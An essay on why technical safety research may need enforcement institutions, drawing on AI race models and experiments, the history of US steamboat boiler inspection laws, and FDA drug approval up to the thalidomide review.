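# Enforcement institutions for safety standards in emerging technologies, and their relation to technical safety research

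## Why safety research may need an enforcer

Technical safety research is the study of how a technology fails and how to prevent the failure. Engineers do it when they crash cars into barriers, and computer scientists do it when they test whether an AI system will help a user make a weapon. Nobody is obliged to use what they learn. A safety standard is a stated requirement for a product, process or organisation, and it can be voluntary or legally binding. An enforcement institution, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, can check whether companies meet a standard and impose consequences on those that do not. A university laboratory may discover a drug's side effects, but it has neither of these powers.

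Governments have set up bodies to enforce safety standards for steam boilers, medicines, cars, nuclear plants and aircraft. They have only begun to do this for AI, though AI safety research is already a field of its own. Whether that research can reduce danger without an enforcer depends largely on the incentives of the companies that would have to apply it.

Enforcement institutions work with a fairly small set of tools, and most of them combine several.

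| Tool | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| Approval before sale | The maker may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it |
| Licence | The regulator permits a company or person to carry on an activity, under conditions, and can withdraw the permission |
| Inspection | Officials with a legal right of access check a site, a product or records |
| Audit | An outside party checks, often one that the company itself hires |
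| Incident reporting | The company must tell the regulator about accidents and near misses |
| Recall | The maker must repair or take back products that customers already own |
| Fine | The violator pays money |
| Shutdown | The regulator orders a plant, product or service to stop |

Regulators also differ in how much of the checking they do themselves. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standard, and the regulator checks afterwards. Under delegated certification, the regulator authorises the maker's employees to do some of its checks. Where a product needs approval before sale, the maker bears the burden of proving it safe, but a regulator that wants a recall usually has to show that the product is dangerous. An industry can also set and police its own standards (self-regulation), and a public regulator can come to serve the industry it oversees (regulatory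 capture).

### Two developers and a prize

Safety research may need an enforcer because companies can leave a safety method unused even when it is well known and effective. Testing takes time or money, and a company that skips it can reach the market sooner than a rival that tests. If the product then fails, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, so the danger is greater than the company's accounts show.

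An invented example shows the size of the incentive. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. At equal speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips safety testing, it has an 80% chance. Testing costs 5. Skipping it brings an expected loss of 10 from accidents, counting only what the developer itself loses. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
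| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer tests | 50 − 5 = 45 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| Developer skips | 80 − 10 = 70 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

Skipping the tests earns a developer 25 more than testing, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore skip and get 40 each, although they would have got 45 each if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table doesn't include harm to outsiders, so an accident could cost bystanders ten times the prize without changing either developer's best choice.

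Suppose researchers now make the test free. The advantage of skipping it falls from 25 to 20, and both developers still skip, because most of the advantage came from saving time. An expected penalty above 25 would reverse the choice even without the free test. The expected penalty is the probability that someone catches and punishes a violation, multiplied by the size of the penalty. If the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 100, which is more than the whole prize. If it catches one in twenty, the fine has to exceed 500, and a company that has just lost the race may be unable to pay. Requiring approval before sale avoids this problem, because a developer that may not sell an untested product gains nothing by finishing it first. Liability in court can also deter skipping, if victims can prove what harmed them and the company has the money to pay.

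Research that makes testing faster can also solve the problem by itself. If testing took no time, each developer would have a 50% chance of winning whether or not it tested. Testing would then earn 45 and skipping 40, so no penalty would be necessary. Even with some delay, testing is still the better choice if a developer that skips it has less than a 55% chance of beating one that tests. Partial progress also helps the regulator. If a faster test reduces the skipper's chance from 80% to 65%, the expected penalty has to exceed only 10, so a fine of just over 40 is enough at the same one-in-four chance of detection.

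But some research makes skipping the test more attractive. A safeguard that made accidents milder, and so cut the developer's loss from skipping the test from 10 to 4, would raise the advantage of skipping from 25 to 31. This is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when a safeguard reduces what one stands to lose.

### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a more general version, on which much later work builds. In its model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. If it succeeds, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between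 teams. A disaster leaves everyone with 0, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

A team that drops all precautions adds 1 to its score. This gain equals the whole spread of skill between the teams when μ = 1, and half of it when μ = 2.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. Against this stands an extra risk of disaster of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(e × n), or at full safety where that figure exceeds 1. Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

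| Teams | μ | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity generally make the race more dangerous. However, with private information and a high μ, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. In this model, the race is always safest when teams have no information about capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. This is a problem for enforcement, which depends on disclosure. A regulator would avoid this problem by keeping the reports it receives confidential, but might not if it published them.

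Newer work does not settle the point. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace. In another 2026 model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, consistent with the earlier result on the number of teams.

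Armstrong and his co-authors also write that, since μ depends mostly on the technology, the best move available to researchers may be to steer research toward approaches with "little return to risk-taking". This is the same idea as the test that takes no time, in different notation. Their model contains no regulator, so it explains why one might want a minimum for s but doesn't show that anyone could enforce it.

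*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduces punishment. In its model, developers race over many rounds and copy whichever strategy earns more. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one (s now stands for relative speed), but if it never takes precautions, it loses everything with probability p. When the prize is large and can be won soon, two thresholds divide the possible races.

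It is better for everyone to be safe than for everyone to be unsafe when p exceeds the lower threshold, 1 − 1/s, because unsafe developers reach the prize s times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Safe behavior spreads by imitation only when p exceeds the upper threshold, 1 − 1/(3s). An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

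When the risk is above 0.78, the danger to the developer is enough to keep it careful, and a rule changes nothing. Between 0.33 and 0.78, everyone would gain if all developers were safe, but they choose not to be, so regulation raises welfare. Below 0.33, forcing everyone to be safe makes the population worse off, because the speed was worth the risk. If the prize is far off, safe strategies tend to win without regulation, and under some conditions the paper even supports encouraging risk-taking. Whether a rule is necessary, redundant or harmful therefore depends on the risk, which someone has to estimate.

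A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models safe developers who can slow down unsafe rivals, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge, but lose some of their own speed in doing so. If the sanction is strong enough to stop the unsafe rival, safe development prevails throughout the middle zone. Outside that zone, the sanction can suppress worthwhile innovation. Rewards that speed up safe developers do not over-regulate in this way.

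In these models, competitors impose the sanctions and lose speed by doing so. An institution outside the race would not have this problem. The models also define welfare as the average benefit to developers. The 2019 paper gets the same zones when it spreads the setback over all participants in the race, but this still leaves out bystanders. If harm to bystanders were counted, regulation would also be worthwhile at some risk levels below 0.33. The over-regulation result therefore applies best to technologies whose failures mainly hurt their developers.

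### What people did in an experimental race

Evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum, which the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%. The main analysis used 2,888 decisions from 338 of the 471 recruits, in 172 pairs.

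Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants did not play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The Unsafe share was 64.0% at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The 10% condition was added after the results from the other two were known.

The clearest pattern they found was imitation. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe. In their preregistered model, the effect was weaker and just missed statistical significance. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. In the simplest analysis that included race position, players who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often. This relationship reversed only when the analysis let the effect of position depend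 on both players' last moves, and the reversed effect was significant in one version (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113).

Fernández Domingos and Han list further limits. The race was short and stylised, the risk was private, and earlier moves affected later ones in ways that rule out a causal reading. Every participant had a rival, so the data cannot show how they would have acted without one. The experiment also had no inspections or fines.

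The most useful result for enforcement may be the flat line between 60% and 90%. Among the four simple strategies in the model, the only equilibrium at 90% is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. Two players who followed this strategy would never play Unsafe, but real participants played Unsafe more than half the time. If companies behaved similarly, which is a large assumption because they employ people to make such calculations, a fine that looked sufficient in theory could be too small in practice.

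### Is safety research optional without regulation?

Some people who work on AI safety go further and argue that safety research can backfire without regulation, because companies can choose whether to use it. The companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general models of their time, often defined in law by training compute or the developer's revenue) differ in how careful they are. In this argument, when researchers publish a new safeguard, only the careful companies adopt it, and doing so slows them down. The research thus helps the least careful company take the lead, and even a small lead grows because more capable models attract more investment and help build their successors.

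We can check this with the two developers from the earlier example. Suppose one is careful by habit and would cause a disaster in 10% of cases if it won, while the other would in 30%. A new test halves the risk from any developer that uses it and takes the same time as before.

| Situation | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| The test does not exist | 20% |
| Only the careful developer tests, and loses time | 25% |
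| Only the careful developer tests, and loses no time | 17.5% |
| An enforcer makes both test | 10% |

In the second row the careful developer wins only 20% of the time, and the discovery of the test has made the world more dangerous. Whether research backfires in this way depends on how much speed the careful developer gives up. With these numbers, research alone still reduces the danger as long as the careful developer keeps more than a 40% chance of winning. Proponents concede that the leading AI companies have stayed close to one another in capability despite different safety practices, which suggests that the handicap has so far been small. Their argument depends on a forecast that the gap will widen.

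A voluntary pledge to test, of the kind that AI companies have made, does not change a developer's incentives to skip testing. The windfall clause, under which developers voluntarily promise to give away a share of any enormous profits, does change those incentives. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the model of Armstrong and his co-authors. The promise shrinks the difference between winning and losing, which has the same effect as reducing enmity. If each developer pledged half the prize to causes that all of them valued as much as their own profit, effective enmity would halve, and in a tight race the winner would choose twice as much safety. But the developers have to believe the promise, and Bova and colleagues note that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings needed to enforce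 it. They also point out that even a practical solution to aligning AI with human values would leave open whether every developer used it.

A good reply to the claim that research is optional is that researchers can reduce what developers give up for safety, and safety measures that require less sacrifice need less enforcement. This holds in politics as well as in the market. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI control research organisation Redwood Research, treats the usefulness a developer gives up for a safety measure as one important predictor of whether the measure is politically feasible, though perhaps not most of the explanation. For example, a legislature might well require a week-long test even if it would never order companies to stop for a year.

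People disagree about how much it helps to make safety easier to achieve. In its *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asks whether AI systems would be safer if a breakthrough gave every developer a way to align many of them, though not all, with little loss of performance. A companion post, *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, uses the same model to conclude that technical safety research alone may not be enough. The benefit of subsidies is also uncertain. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper computing power can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance grows faster as developers use more of it.

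The other reply, that nobody can enforce a standard until there is a way to measure safety, seems to me harder to answer.

If a rule says only that AI systems must be "safe", an inspector has nothing specific to check. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety research consists of risk evaluation. A regulator would use these evaluations to decide whether a company had complied. Regulators would also need them to apply the zones of Han and colleagues, because a regulator that cannot estimate the risk cannot tell a race that needs a rule from one that a rule would harm. An agency also needs staff who understand the evaluations.

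This reply implies that enforcement depends on research, but it does not imply that enforcement is unnecessary, and research also depends on enforcement. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if competition doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI systems before the next one replaces it, and that competing companies move people and computing power from safety to capability. An enforcer that slowed the race would give researchers more time to build the measurements it relied on.

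### What historical analogies can show

Formal models do not show whether a real institution can detect violations and enforce its penalties, so people turn to history. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the US research organisation RAND, compares four technologies often cited in the AI debate.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
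| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that authorities can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the field in the mid-1970s, and Vermeer warns that later changes in biotechnology complicate the comparison. His choice of analogy for AI depends on how the technology develops. If AI poses grave risks, needs large resources and depends on physical assets that authorities can monitor, he thinks elements of nuclear governance may fit. If its risks are minimal, governments could leave most standards to private bodies, as they did with the Internet. If it is dangerous and easy to build, he leans toward the genetic engineering model, in which researchers and public bodies agree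 on norms.

Vermeer uses encryption as a cautionary example. For about two decades, the US government classified encryption products as munitions and restricted the export of strong ones. The controls probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but determined users obtained it anyway. There is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Products built with deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends mainly on controlling software or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), which people can copy as easily as any other file.

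Such a comparison can show that a tool has worked somewhere, what it required, and how it failed. This is enough to refute claims that nobody can govern a dangerous technology, or that a treaty or a moratorium always succeeds. It cannot yield a success rate, since Vermeer picked his cases largely because influential people had already proposed copying them, and we cannot observe how the same technologies would have developed without the same controls. He also finds that none of the four is a perfect analogue. For example, catastrophic scenarios for AI lack the detail that made nuclear war a basis for agreement between enemies.

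None of the four histories he selected is mainly about an agency that checks whether competing companies' products are safe for users, as the regulators of medicines, cars and aircraft do. This gap matters for the case of the two developers and their prize.

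## Steamboat boilers and the first federal inspectors

Congress passed the first federal safety law in the United States in 1838 to regulate steamboats, after the government had paid scientists to find out why boilers exploded. The law did little good for fourteen years. A second law in 1852 gave inspectors government pay and a test to apply, and explosions became much rarer. The research came some fifteen years before working enforcement, so the case gives a rough idea of what research achieved alone.

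### Why boilers burst

On the Mississippi and its tributaries, a typical steamboat carried a row of wrought-iron boilers, each a cylinder about 42 inches across with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Flues, pipes that carried hot gas from the fire, ran through the water. The water had to cover the flues, because exposed metal overheats and weakens. But the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept up steam at the landing to save time, so the water could sink dangerously low. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that the overwhelming majority of boiler explosions happened at or near docks.

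Crews knew that low water and explosions went together, but they didn't know why. Some people thought overheated water split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen blew up. A respected steam engineer taught that fresh water flashed into steam with explosive force when it reached an overheated boiler. Anyone who believed him had a reason not to add water just when the boiler needed it. Western boatmen thought only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler.

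In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about sixty people near Memphis, and the House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. He hired two men to collect evidence, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them and said the matter was none of the government's business, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology magazine. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, had formed a committee on explosions. The committee had no money for experiments, so Ingham offered to pay for them. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, drew up a list of tests that would cost about $1,500 and supervised the work. Historians regard Ingham's funding as the first federal grant for scientific research.

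Bache's group built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one, both with thermometers and gauges. Injecting water into a boiler full of hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further. They also showed that water did not break up into explosive gas. They then raised the pressure slowly in test boilers at a quarry outside the city until the boilers burst, which showed that boilers could burst without a sudden jump in pressure. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how heat affected the strength of iron, steel and copper.

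The Philadelphia group also tested safety devices. French law required steamboat boilers to carry plugs of an alloy that melted at a set temperature and let steam escape or set off an alarm. The group found that steam pressure could force some of the metals out of the alloy, making the plug unreliable. Bache proposed shielding the plug inside a tube.

The Institute reported to Congress in 1836 and 1837. It recommended government inspection and certification of boilers, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for violations. The researchers evidently did not expect their findings to be enough on their own. Few boatmen saw the findings, because apart from the version in its own journal, the Institute printed only 500 copies of the report.

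### An opinion for five dollars

Congress at first did nothing about steamboat boiler explosions. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, lists the obstacles: opposition from steamboat owners, disagreement about the causes of explosions, and doubts about whether Congress could interfere with private property. In April 1838, the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people by one count. That July, Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*.

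Under this Act, a federal district judge appointed inspectors when an owner applied for one. The inspector examined the boilers every six months, gave his opinion on whether they were "sound and fit for use", and collected five dollars from the owner. According to Langlois and colleagues, these fees were his only income from the job. The Act set no test or pressure limit, so two honest inspectors could disagree about the same boiler without either being wrong. The owner had to submit the inspector's certificate to keep his licence, but the Act didn't explicitly require the opinion on it to be favourable.

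One provision may even have made boilers more dangerous. It required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which kept the pressure down but also let water escape as steam while the pump was idle. A failed bill of 1832 had come closer to addressing the real danger, because it would have banned building up steam at a stop without enough water in the boiler.

Congress put more trust in the courts. A crew member whose negligence cost a life faced up to ten years' hard labour. If a boiler burst, the court presumed negligence until the owner disproved it. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

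A committee of the U.S. Congress later countered the argument that owners would look after safety in their own interest by pointing out that owners were usually groups of investors who left the business to agents. But Congress still did not know what to tell inspectors to do. In 1843 it asked a panel of examiners whether water pressure was the best way to test a boiler and what the legal limit on steam pressure should be. In 1849 the Patent Office reprinted long extracts from the Franklin Institute's work in 10,000 copies.

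### The Act of 1852

In 1852 Congress received the *Memorial of Alfred Guthrie, a practical engineer*, which reported his own investigation into the causes of boiler explosions. That August, Congress replaced the inspection system for passenger steamers.

| | 1838 Act | 1852 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses inspectors | District judge, at the owner's request | Customs collector, supervising inspector and judge, with Treasury approval |
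| Who pays them | Owner, $5 per inspection | Government |
| Boiler test | None specified | Water pressure at 1.5 times the working pressure, every year (high-pressure boilers) |
| Pressure limit | None | 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new boiler |
| Boiler iron | No rule | Maker's stamp on every plate |
| Engineers and pilots | Owner must employ enough skilled engineers | One-year licence that inspectors can revoke |
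| Explosion as evidence of negligence | Yes, unless the owner disproves it | No longer |

In the water test, called a hydrostatic test, the inspector fills the boiler with cool water and pumps it up to the test pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or tears but does not explode. The tension in a cylinder's wall is the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the thickness. For the standard boiler, 42 inches across with quarter-inch walls, this gives 9,240 pounds per square inch at the working pressure of 110, and 13,860 at the test pressure of 165. Inspectors had to rate other boilers by their strength relative to this one. By that formula, a boiler 48 inches across with the same walls could have a working pressure of only 96 pounds per square inch, and its owner could no longer get a higher limit by finding a more lenient inspector.

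Inspectors also had to make sure that the boilers had enough water "whether such vessel is in motion or not". Many boats already had a "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the boat was docked, so the law required the rest to do what safer boats were doing. The stamp on each plate recorded the maker, the place and the quality of the iron, and anyone who made a steamboat boiler from unstamped iron owed a $500 penalty.

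Local boards of two inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers, licensed engineers and pilots. They could revoke a licence for incompetence or negligence, and the holder could appeal within thirty days to a supervising inspector. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors for their knowledge of steam navigation. They also oversaw the local boards and could report a negligent one to the Treasury Secretary, who could dismiss its members. Engineers had to point out defects to inspectors or lose their licences.

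Steamboat owners in the West supported much of this. They wanted the government to pay for inspections and supported licensing engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoner's dilemma for the owners, because none of them could now undercut the others by hiring unqualified men.

The Act did not cover ferries, tugs, towing boats or steamers under 150 tons, as Scientific American reported in *Steamboat Inspectors*. In another piece in 1853, the magazine complained that most boats in its own district were still not ready and that inspectors had been "too free and easy" with the owners.

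The Treasury also backed a safety device that apparently worked poorly. Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, had developed a "safety guard" that used a fusible alloy to warn the engineer of overheating, an idea closely tied to Bache's experiments. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the Treasury put it on hundreds of boats by 1855. Engineers called it "humbug" and resented losing control over their machinery, and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s. Despite the device's good scientific credentials, the people who ran boilers every day were better judges of it than the Treasury was.

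### Did the law reduce explosions?

The historian John G. Burke, in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), presented this history as one of failed self-interest and increasingly enlightened regulation. Langlois and colleagues tested his account using new estimates of traffic on the western rivers. The totals below are their accident rates multiplied by their traffic figures. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile.

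| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 3.0 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–44 | 48 | 366 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 76 |
| 1845–52 | 103 | 1,191 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 99 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 20.8 | 2.3 | 28 |

In the eight years after the 1852 Act, explosions fell by more than half, although traffic rose by more than 70%. Each explosion still killed about twelve people on average, so deaths fell because explosions became less frequent.

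A before-and-after comparison like this can mislead, because the explosion rate also halved after the 1838 Act, yet Langlois and colleagues find no significant effect of that law once they allow for the long-run trend toward safety. They do find a significant effect for the 1852 Act, equivalent to a cut of about 65% in the explosion rate. The effect disappears when they date the law to 1848 or 1850 instead, and is weaker when they date it to 1854 or 1856. They also test whether the factors behind explosions worked differently before and after the Act, and conclude that they did. Their paper is a first draft, and the statistic it prints for this test (5.31) doesn't match its own inputs, which give about 3.9, but that is still above the threshold of 2.71.

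They then project the old pattern forward, and their figures imply that without the Act or some other change there would have been about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. At twelve deaths per explosion, the difference is roughly 1,000 lives. However, the gap narrows from 22 projected and 5 actual explosions in 1853 to 10 projected and 6 actual in 1860. If the projection is right, much of the law's effect was to bring forward improvements that would have come anyway.

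Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may have mattered more than its inspectors. Boats had been getting safer for decades, and doctor pumps, clearer glass water gauges and stronger boiler heads came into wide use just before 1852.

I find this hard to reconcile with their own numbers. The explosion rate barely fell between 1839–44 and 1845–52, and the death rate rose. The widely printed report of 1849 did not bring a quick improvement either, with 16 explosions in 1850 and 16 in 1852. There were 5 in 1853, the first year of the new inspections. Better equipment spreads gradually, so it does not easily explain such a drop. Langlois and colleagues credit the hydrostatic test in particular, but the test, the licences and the feed-water rule were all introduced together, so the data can't show which part of the Act caused the drop.

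Their series also stops in 1860. In 1865 a boiler burst on the *Sultana* as it travelled up the Mississippi from Memphis. The explosion and fire killed more than 1,500 of the 2,300 people aboard, many of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. The death toll was more than two and a half times that of all western-river explosions from 1853 to 1860 combined. With the *Sultana* added to the table, more people died after the Act than in the eight years before it.

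According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, the inspection service escaped blame because it had certified the *Sultana* for only 376 passengers. Owners who exceeded such a limit owed the fare plus ten dollars for each extra passenger, which for the *Sultana* would have come to about $19,000 plus the fares. This penalty went to anyone who sued for it, so enforcement depended on a lawsuit after the voyage. Inspectors also had little power over captains. After an explosion in the 1850s, a correspondent explained in Scientific American's *The Recent Steamboat Explosions* that inspectors had revoked the engineer's licence but had no authority over the captain and mate, who were not licensed officers. Congress extended licensing to captains in 1871.

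### The engineers' own code

Federal inspectors examined steamboat boilers closely, but most boilers were on land, and the United States left most factories alone. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* said that land boilers outnumbered those on the water by hundreds to one and that state supervision of them amounted to almost nothing. The handbook *Steam* counts 170 reported boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, with 259 deaths. According to Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, France had set national safety standards for boilers, while Britain relied on self-regulation by industrialists.

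Some of the pressure for common rules came from the manufacturers. In January 1903 a committee of the American Boiler Manufacturers' Association met the federal supervising inspectors and presented a plan to rewrite the steamboat boiler rules around a uniform specification. Meier reported on the campaign that June in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*.

In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the state afterwards wrote detailed boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then wrote a code for designing and building boilers, which states adopted into law. ASME cannot shut down a factory, so its code binds owners only where a government has adopted it. Congress had written plate thickness and working pressure into the statute itself in 1852, but with the ASME code, engineers could revise the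 technical rules as boilers changed, while states supplied the penalties.

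## Drug approval and the Food and Drug Administration

Unlike the boiler inspectors of 1852, who did their own testing, drug regulators mostly review tests done by others. In the United States, the maker of a new medicine pays for the trials and must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and works before selling it. Congress moved this burden of proof to the maker for safety in 1938 and for efficacy in 1962. Before that, under a 1906 law, officials had to prove in court that a product already on sale broke the rules.

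### The Poison Squad and the 1906 Act

Harvey Wiley, a chemist and physician, became chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture in 1883 and made food adulteration his bureau's main concern. Broad food and drug bills had been before Congress since 1879. According to Young's *The Long Struggle for the Law*, the earliest bills arose because honest manufacturers were losing sales to cheaper adulterated goods. These manufacturers wanted a national law but could not agree on its contents.

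In 1902 Wiley began feeding preservatives to healthy young volunteers to find out whether the chemicals harmed people. FDA's *Harvey W. Wiley* puts his budget at $5,000. Newspapers called the volunteers the Poison Squad, and the public learned about adulteration and the food and drug bill from the coverage. Wiley also toured the country giving speeches, and built a coalition of women's clubs, journalists, doctors, state chemists and reform-minded businesses. Whiskey and patent-medicine interests still held up the bill until 1906, when Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described Chicago's packing plants and meat sales fell by half. President Theodore Roosevelt then insisted that the House vote on the bill.

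The 1906 Act banned adulterated and mislabelled food and drugs from interstate trade and required labels to disclose alcohol and certain narcotics, but nobody had to test a drug before selling it. Wiley's bureau, which later became the FDA, had to find violations and prepare cases for the courts. In 1916 it tested Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment and found mainly mineral oil. Stanley paid a $20 fine, according to Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. The government also went to court over Banbar, a useless diabetes remedy sold as an alternative to insulin. An FDA history page explains that officials disproved the maker's evidence but lost because they had not shown that he meant to defraud anyone.

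### A poison sold as an elixir

Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, saved many lives in the 1930s, but patients had to swallow large, unpleasant pills. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. The company did not test for toxicity, although medical journals had already published evidence that the solvent damaged kidneys.

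The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining supply, and with local officials they recovered all but six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could legally seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution". "Elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it had none.

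The FDA also lacked the scientists and laboratories to find the poison. The American Medical Association's laboratory identified the solvent as the toxic ingredient, and the FDA asked Eugene Geiling, a pharmacologist at the University of Chicago, to run animal experiments. Frances Kelsey, one of his graduate students, watched the rats and later described the work in an oral history for the FDA. Some rats got only the drug, some only the solvent, some the commercial product, and some a harmless liquid. Every group that received the solvent developed kidney failure.

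Any competent laboratory could have done this before the product went on sale. The science was no better in Canada, but a Canadian company that wanted to use diethylene glycol in vanilla extract at about the same time had to ask its government for permission. Government pharmacologists wanted to know more about the chemical's toxicity first, and the company withdrew its request once news of the elixir arrived.

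The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act introduced a similar requirement for American drugs. Before selling a new drug, its maker had to submit evidence that it was safe, including details of its chemistry and results from animal tests and clinical studies. If the FDA raised no objection within sixty days, the drug could go on sale.

### What Kelsey asked for

Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960 as one of about a dozen medical officers who reviewed new drugs, several of them part-time. In September her supervisors gave her an application they thought would be easy. The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati wanted to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill sold in Germany since 1957.

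Merrell had sent about thirty doctors' reports, most of which Kelsey considered testimonials rather than studies. The FDA's chemist found errors in the translations from German, and its pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, Kelsey's husband, also a pharmacologist, noticed a claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose and said this was true of no other substance. Kelsey declared the application incomplete and listed its faults. Merrell repeatedly added material and resubmitted it, and each time she had to object again before the sixty days ran out.

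Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in long-term users of the drug. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not told her about it. In May she wrote to him that "the burden of proof that the drug is safe … lies with the applicant" (Upworthy Science, *How one doctor single handedly saved thousands of babies from birth defects*). She also asked for evidence about pregnancy, because a drug that could injure an adult's nerves after a few months of use might injure a fetus exposed for nine months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It was unwilling to do another study and offered a label warning instead.

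The company pressed Kelsey by telephone and in person. In September 1961 it brought its clinical investigators to a conference to argue its case. They criticized the FDA until someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, which nobody had the data to answer. Later that month Murray asked for a release date so that the pills could reach shops by Christmas, according to Kelsey's memo in KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019). WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her view that "the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs".

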